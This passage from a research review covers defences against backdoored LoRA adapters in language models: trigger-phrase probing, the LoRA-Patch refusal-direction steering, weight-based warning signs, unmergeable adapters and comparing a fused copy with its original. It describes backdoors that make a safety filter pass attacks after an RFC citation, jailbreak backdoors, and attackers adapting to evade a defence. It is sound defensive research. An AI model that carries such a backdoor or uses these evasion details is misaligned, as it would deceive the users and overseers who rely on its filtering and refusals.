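Travis Lelle tried a simple version in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026). The program tested 64 random openings for a prompt, then improved the best one by changing one token at a time. It separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones, but with so few adapters, a useless measure would do the same about once in 20 attempts. An older method, which adds random text to the input and measures how much the answer varies, ranked all six adapters the wrong way round.

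These adapters had only two possible answers, so it was clear which wrong answer the program should look for. With a chatbot that can write anything, the defender needs some idea of what the backdoor does before they can measure a search's progress.

### Probing with a fixed set of phrases

Lelle's main study used a simpler test with no search. The adapters turned Qwen2.5-1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or benign. The backdoor made the filter label an attack as benign when it came after a citation of a particular internet standard (an RFC). Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and recorded how often the filter labeled those attacks benign.

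Lelle summarised the results with two numbers. One is the average rate over all the phrases, and the other is the gap between the highest rate and that average. A backdoor that responds to one phrase produces a large gap, while one that responds to many phrases also raises the average. These are three of the adapters:

| Adapter | Highest rate | Average rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
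| Weak backdoor | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Strong backdoor | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Lelle set the alarm thresholds for the gap and the average at the highest values among four clean adapters. All 30 backdoored adapters exceeded both thresholds. Removing the exact trigger from the phrases didn't change this result, because citations of other RFCs also activated the backdoor. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the gap missed five adapters and the average missed four, all with weak backdoors.

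It is hard to predict which phrases will be close enough to a trigger to activate the backdoor. When Lelle trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, the backdoor came to depend on the opening word "per" instead of "RFC". The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", included as a harmless control, begins with the same token, and it let attacks through 85 to 90 per cent of the time on the two strongly backdoored adapters.

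A different trigger, worded as a claim of administrator authority, was much harder to find. Without related phrases, the gaps for three backdoored adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean one. The average clearly flagged two of the three and was right at the threshold for the other.

The thresholds correctly classified seven Qwen2.5-7B adapters and four Llama adapters. Lelle concludes that the thresholds carry over to other models without adjustment, but only one adapter in each group was clean. In the experiment with the administrator trigger, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on the full set of phrases, above the 0.025 threshold. The paper does not discuss this result, which would have been a false alarm.

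Lelle trained all the backdoored adapters on poisoned data and made none by fusion. Probing uses only a model's answers, so it should work on a fused adapter too. The fused Vicuna model also tends to respond to loose rewordings of its trigger, which would help. But one of the LoRATK triggers was an invented word, which a list of plausible phrases probably wouldn't include.

### Repairs that need no trigger

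A defender who knows nothing about the backdoor might try to improve the model's behaviour in general. In the LoRATK study, Liu and colleagues merged a "Safety LoRA", an adapter trained on examples of safe behaviour, into already fused adapters. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.57 to 90.55 per cent on MedQA and from 99.60 to 98.46 per cent on MBPP. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safety LoRA suits more visible problems, such as toxic language. Its creators had not proposed it as a defence against backdoors.

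Further training on clean data also did little to remove the backdoors. Dong and colleagues continued training three attacked adapters on clean conversations for up to 3,750 steps, twice the length of their usual training runs. The backdoors still succeeded at a high rate, and the fused one was especially resistant. This may be because clean conversations rarely contain the trigger, so training rarely penalises the model's response to it.

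*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for adapters trained on poisoned maths data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of five backdoors was 76.77 per cent before further training on clean data and 78.38 per cent after. When the adapter was pruned, by deleting some of its weights, the rate was 80.20 per cent.

Huo and colleagues' own method changes the model's internal numbers as it runs, without altering the adapter's weights. At each layer, the model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, h. They average h over harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless ones. The result, called the refusal direction, roughly separates requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. This direction moved moderately when they attached a clean maths adapter to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and considerably more with each of five backdoored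 adapters.

The patch pushes the model back towards refusing. In each of the last eight layers, it replaces h with

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the suspect model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. Both have length one. Preparing a patch takes under 20 seconds and needs no trigger or poisoned examples.

The table gives the backdoors' average success rate, then task accuracy, in per cent.

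| Base model | Task | No defence | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Maths | 76.77 / 72.27 | 38.97 / 70.27 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Commonsense | 73.54 / 82.40 | 42.02 / 82.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths | 73.74 / 70.60 | 40.20 / 69.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Commonsense | 75.36 / 79.70 | 60.37 / 80.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Maths | 78.18 / 59.68 | 50.11 / 57.40 |
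| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Commonsense | 78.59 / 80.20 | 71.12 / 79.87 |

This is a real improvement over the other repairs and lowers accuracy only slightly. But the backdoors still worked at least 39 per cent of the time on average, and the patch barely helped on Mistral's commonsense adapters.

The default settings may not be the best. Huo and colleagues normally drew harmless prompts from the adapter's own task. When they used general instructions instead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate fell to about 23 per cent and accuracy rose slightly.

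All five backdoors were jailbreaks. The patch adds the same push towards refusal to every input, so it may be compensating for the backdoor without removing it. There is no clear reason for it to stop a model from recommending Amazon, and it could make a refusal backdoor worse. Tests on harmless but sensitive questions would also help, because maths scores are unlikely to reveal a model that has become too cautious.

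The effect of patching depends heavily on which layers are patched. Patching the middle layers lowered both the success rate and maths accuracy to zero. Patching every layer also lowered accuracy to zero but raised the success rate to 100 per cent. The model had probably stopped producing sensible text, and the scoring may have counted nonsense as compliance because it contained no refusal. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret when accuracy is this low.

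LoRA-Patch is also less effective against an attacker who prepares for it. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters with the defence in mind, its average reduction in the attack success rate fell from 55.58 to 21.50 per cent of the starting rate. None of the adapters in the main experiments were made by fusion, and a fused backdoor might move the refusal direction differently.

### Warning signs in the weights

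Checking the weights would be more convenient than testing answers, because it requires no guess about the trigger. Dong and colleagues looked at the largest singular value of each adapter's query and value updates, which is the most that an update can stretch an input of fixed length. Their attacked adapters clustered together, while clean adapters from Hugging Face were widely spread. However, clean adapters trained with the same settings as the attacked ones fell close to the same cluster, so the clustering reflected the training settings rather than the backdoor.

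In the May 2026 study, Lelle also found that measures of whether an update was concentrated in a few directions did little better than guessing. A measure of size worked much better. For each matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, Lelle calculated

‖BA‖ / √(n_in × n_out)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is the typical size of one entry in the update. Lelle then measured how much this size varied across the adapter's 196 matrices, using the standard deviation.

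On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the four clean adapters scored between 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the 30 backdoored ones between 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. The scores took less than a second to calculate and identified even the weak backdoors that probing had missed. Such a clean split among 34 adapters is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lowest backdoored score was only about 1 per cent above the highest clean one.

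The method failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Clean adapters scored between 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.32 × 10⁻⁵, and backdoored ones between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. The random starting point of training affected the score more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 measures that Lelle tried detected only nine of 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. On Llama-3.2-1B, the original measure failed again. The average size separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, but with 19 measures and only six adapters, that could easily be chance.

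Even on the model where it worked, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

Fusion could have a larger effect on the weights. If the task and backdoor updates are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their sum is √2 times as large as either, an increase of 41 per cent, which is far more than the differences in Lelle's study. But to detect the increase, a defender would need to know how large the task update should have been, and updates for different tasks already vary widely in size. Lelle could compare adapters trained for the same task with nearly identical settings, but a defender checking strangers' adapters on a hub can't.

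Lelle also ran one backdoored adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 lowered the backdoor's success rate from 73.3 to 3.3 per cent. Replacing the value matrix's outputs never lowered it below 46.7 per cent. This agrees with earlier experiments in which removing the feed-forward part weakened or disabled a backdoor. However, repairing an adapter by replacing its outputs requires a clean adapter for the same task, and someone who has one could use it instead.

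### Unusual layouts and awkward text

Feed-forward-only fusion can leave a simpler clue, which is an unusual layout. Adding a feed-forward backdoor to a task adapter on Q and V produces an adapter on Q, V and the feed-forward part. Liu and colleagues say that typically fewer than ten harmless adapters have this layout, so a hub could flag such adapters with few false alarms. But layout alone is not a dependable test, because a backdoored adapter can have a common layout.

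Liu and colleagues also considered perplexity, and reported a shift from 7.88 to 8.16. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so this is an increase in loss of

ln(8.16) − ln(7.88) ≈ 0.035

per token. Individual answers vary far more than this, as the scores of single replies in the FUSION experiments showed.

Suppose each answer's average loss is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of a clean model's answers would flag only about 6 per cent of answers from a model with this shift. Averaging over many answers could reveal the shift but not its cause, because adding a harmless adapter can also change perplexity.

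### Adapters that resist merging

The creator of a task adapter could try to prevent fusion in advance. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, proposed TRAP², a way of training adapters to work at full weight but fail at other weights. If ΔW is the adapter's update, s is a randomly chosen weight other than 1, and L is the loss, training minimises

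L(ΔW) − λ·w(s)·L(sΔW)

The minus sign penalizes the adapter for doing well at weight s. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty, and w(s) increases it at small weights.

On eight image tasks, the protected adapters averaged 88.13 per cent accuracy when used alone, almost the same as ordinary adapters. Jang and colleagues then merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones, using the merge weight that worked best. Merging by simple addition gave an average accuracy of 23.12 per cent, compared with 48.27 per cent when none of the adapters was protected and 42.48 per cent for the base model alone. Protected maths adapters for Llama-3.1-8B also worked normally alone but performed much worse when merged with another adapter.

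This would be a weaker defence against the attacks described here. FUSION adds the backdoor without scaling down the task adapter, and LoRATK often does the same. In that case, the task adapter stays at weight 1, where TRAP² trains it to work. If the backdoor is in other modules, the task adapter's own matrices don't change at all.

TRAP² would therefore probably not stop a backdoor placed in other modules. This is an inference from how the method works, because the main experiments did not test that case. However, the backdoor would still change the task adapter's inputs, which might make an adapter trained to be fragile fail. TRAP² seems more likely to interfere with CBA, which usually gives the task adapter less than full weight.

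The protection also has to be added before the attacker downloads the adapter, so it doesn't help the thousands of adapters already online. It hinders people who want to merge adapters for legitimate reasons, too.

### Comparing a copy with the original

A fused adapter is a modified copy of a task adapter that is often still public. This suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does. The reasoning below is based on the arithmetic, not on experiments.

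Let T be the full update from the original task adapter and D the update from the backdoor adapter. If the attacker shares their exact sum, S, then

S − T = (T + D) − T = D

In the earlier two-dimensional example with the tilted backdoor, the fused update has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the task adapter's rows, (1, 0) and (0, 0), leaves (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which is the backdoor's update. It affects only output 2 and responds most strongly to the trigger.

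The defender should compare the products BA, including their scaling constants, because two identical adapters can store their small matrices in different orders. This doesn't require building the full matrices. Place the suspect's B beside the negative of the original's B, and stack the suspect's A on top of the original's A. If the joined matrices are B* and A*, the squared size of the difference is

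‖S − T‖² = trace(B*ᵀB* · A*A*ᵀ)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For adapters of rank 32 and 16, the two matrices inside the trace are only 48 by 48. If the result is zero up to rounding error, the copy is unchanged.

A larger difference shows that someone changed the adapter, but the change could be a harmless merge or an honest attempt to improve it. To investigate, the defender can attach the difference alone to the base model and look for odd behaviour. This could work especially well on an over-poisoned backdoor, which might cause odd behaviour even on ordinary prompts without the task adapter to suppress it.

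Other merge weights make the result less tidy. If S = w₁T + w₂D, subtraction gives

S − T = (w₁ − 1)T + w₂D

so some of the task adapter remains unless w₁ is 1. When the two adapters use different modules, the defender can read w₁ directly from the matrices that only the task adapter changed. If the attacker summed the small matrices before multiplying them, the difference also contains cross-terms. In each of these cases the copy still differs from the original, even though the backdoor is harder to isolate.

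A hub could also search for the original automatically. If T and D are equally large and unrelated, the cosine similarity between S and T is about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Most other adapters should score much lower against S. With around 1,000 public adapters for a popular base model, comparing a new upload with all of them would be manageable.

Reusing one backdoor adapter gives the defender another advantage. If two copies come from different task adapters, then

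S₁ − T₁ = S₂ − T₂ = D

Once a defender has isolated D from one copy, a hub could look for it in every other adapter for the same base model. If the backdoor is fused only into the feed-forward layers, two copies made from attention-only task adapters would have matching feed-forward updates. Unrelated adapters should not match in this way, so a match could expose both copies even if the defender has neither original task adapter.

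The check fails if the original is private, deleted or impossible to identify. It also finds nothing if the original already had the backdoor, because the copy and the original are then the same. Further training after fusion, or blending the adapters unevenly as methods such as CBA do, would mix D with other changes.

Sometimes a defender receives a whole model with the adapter already merged into the base weights. Lelle notes that the adapter's update may then no longer be recoverable. Subtracting the exact base weights would work in principle, but rounding can introduce errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. The typical entry in Lelle's updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B was only about 0.0002, so rounding could distort much of the update.

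### Getting the adapter from its author

Someone who has found the original adapter rarely needs to repair a fused copy, because they can download the original from its author instead. This avoids a fused copy as long as the author is honest and the account is secure. Dong and colleagues advise people to use trusted sources and avoid adapters from unknown developers.

Signed releases would make it easier to verify that an adapter hasn't been altered. The author uses a secret key to create a signature for the exact file, and users check it with a matching public key. Adding a backdoor changes the file, so the old signature no longer matches. An attacker can sign the altered copy with a different key, so users need a reliable way to know which key belongs to the author. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the adapter is safe.

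Dong and colleagues also want models, datasets and adapters to have traceable identities, so that a hub can warn users and withdraw affected files once someone finds a problem. For models that operate software, they recommend running them in a restricted environment or filtering their output, which can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor.
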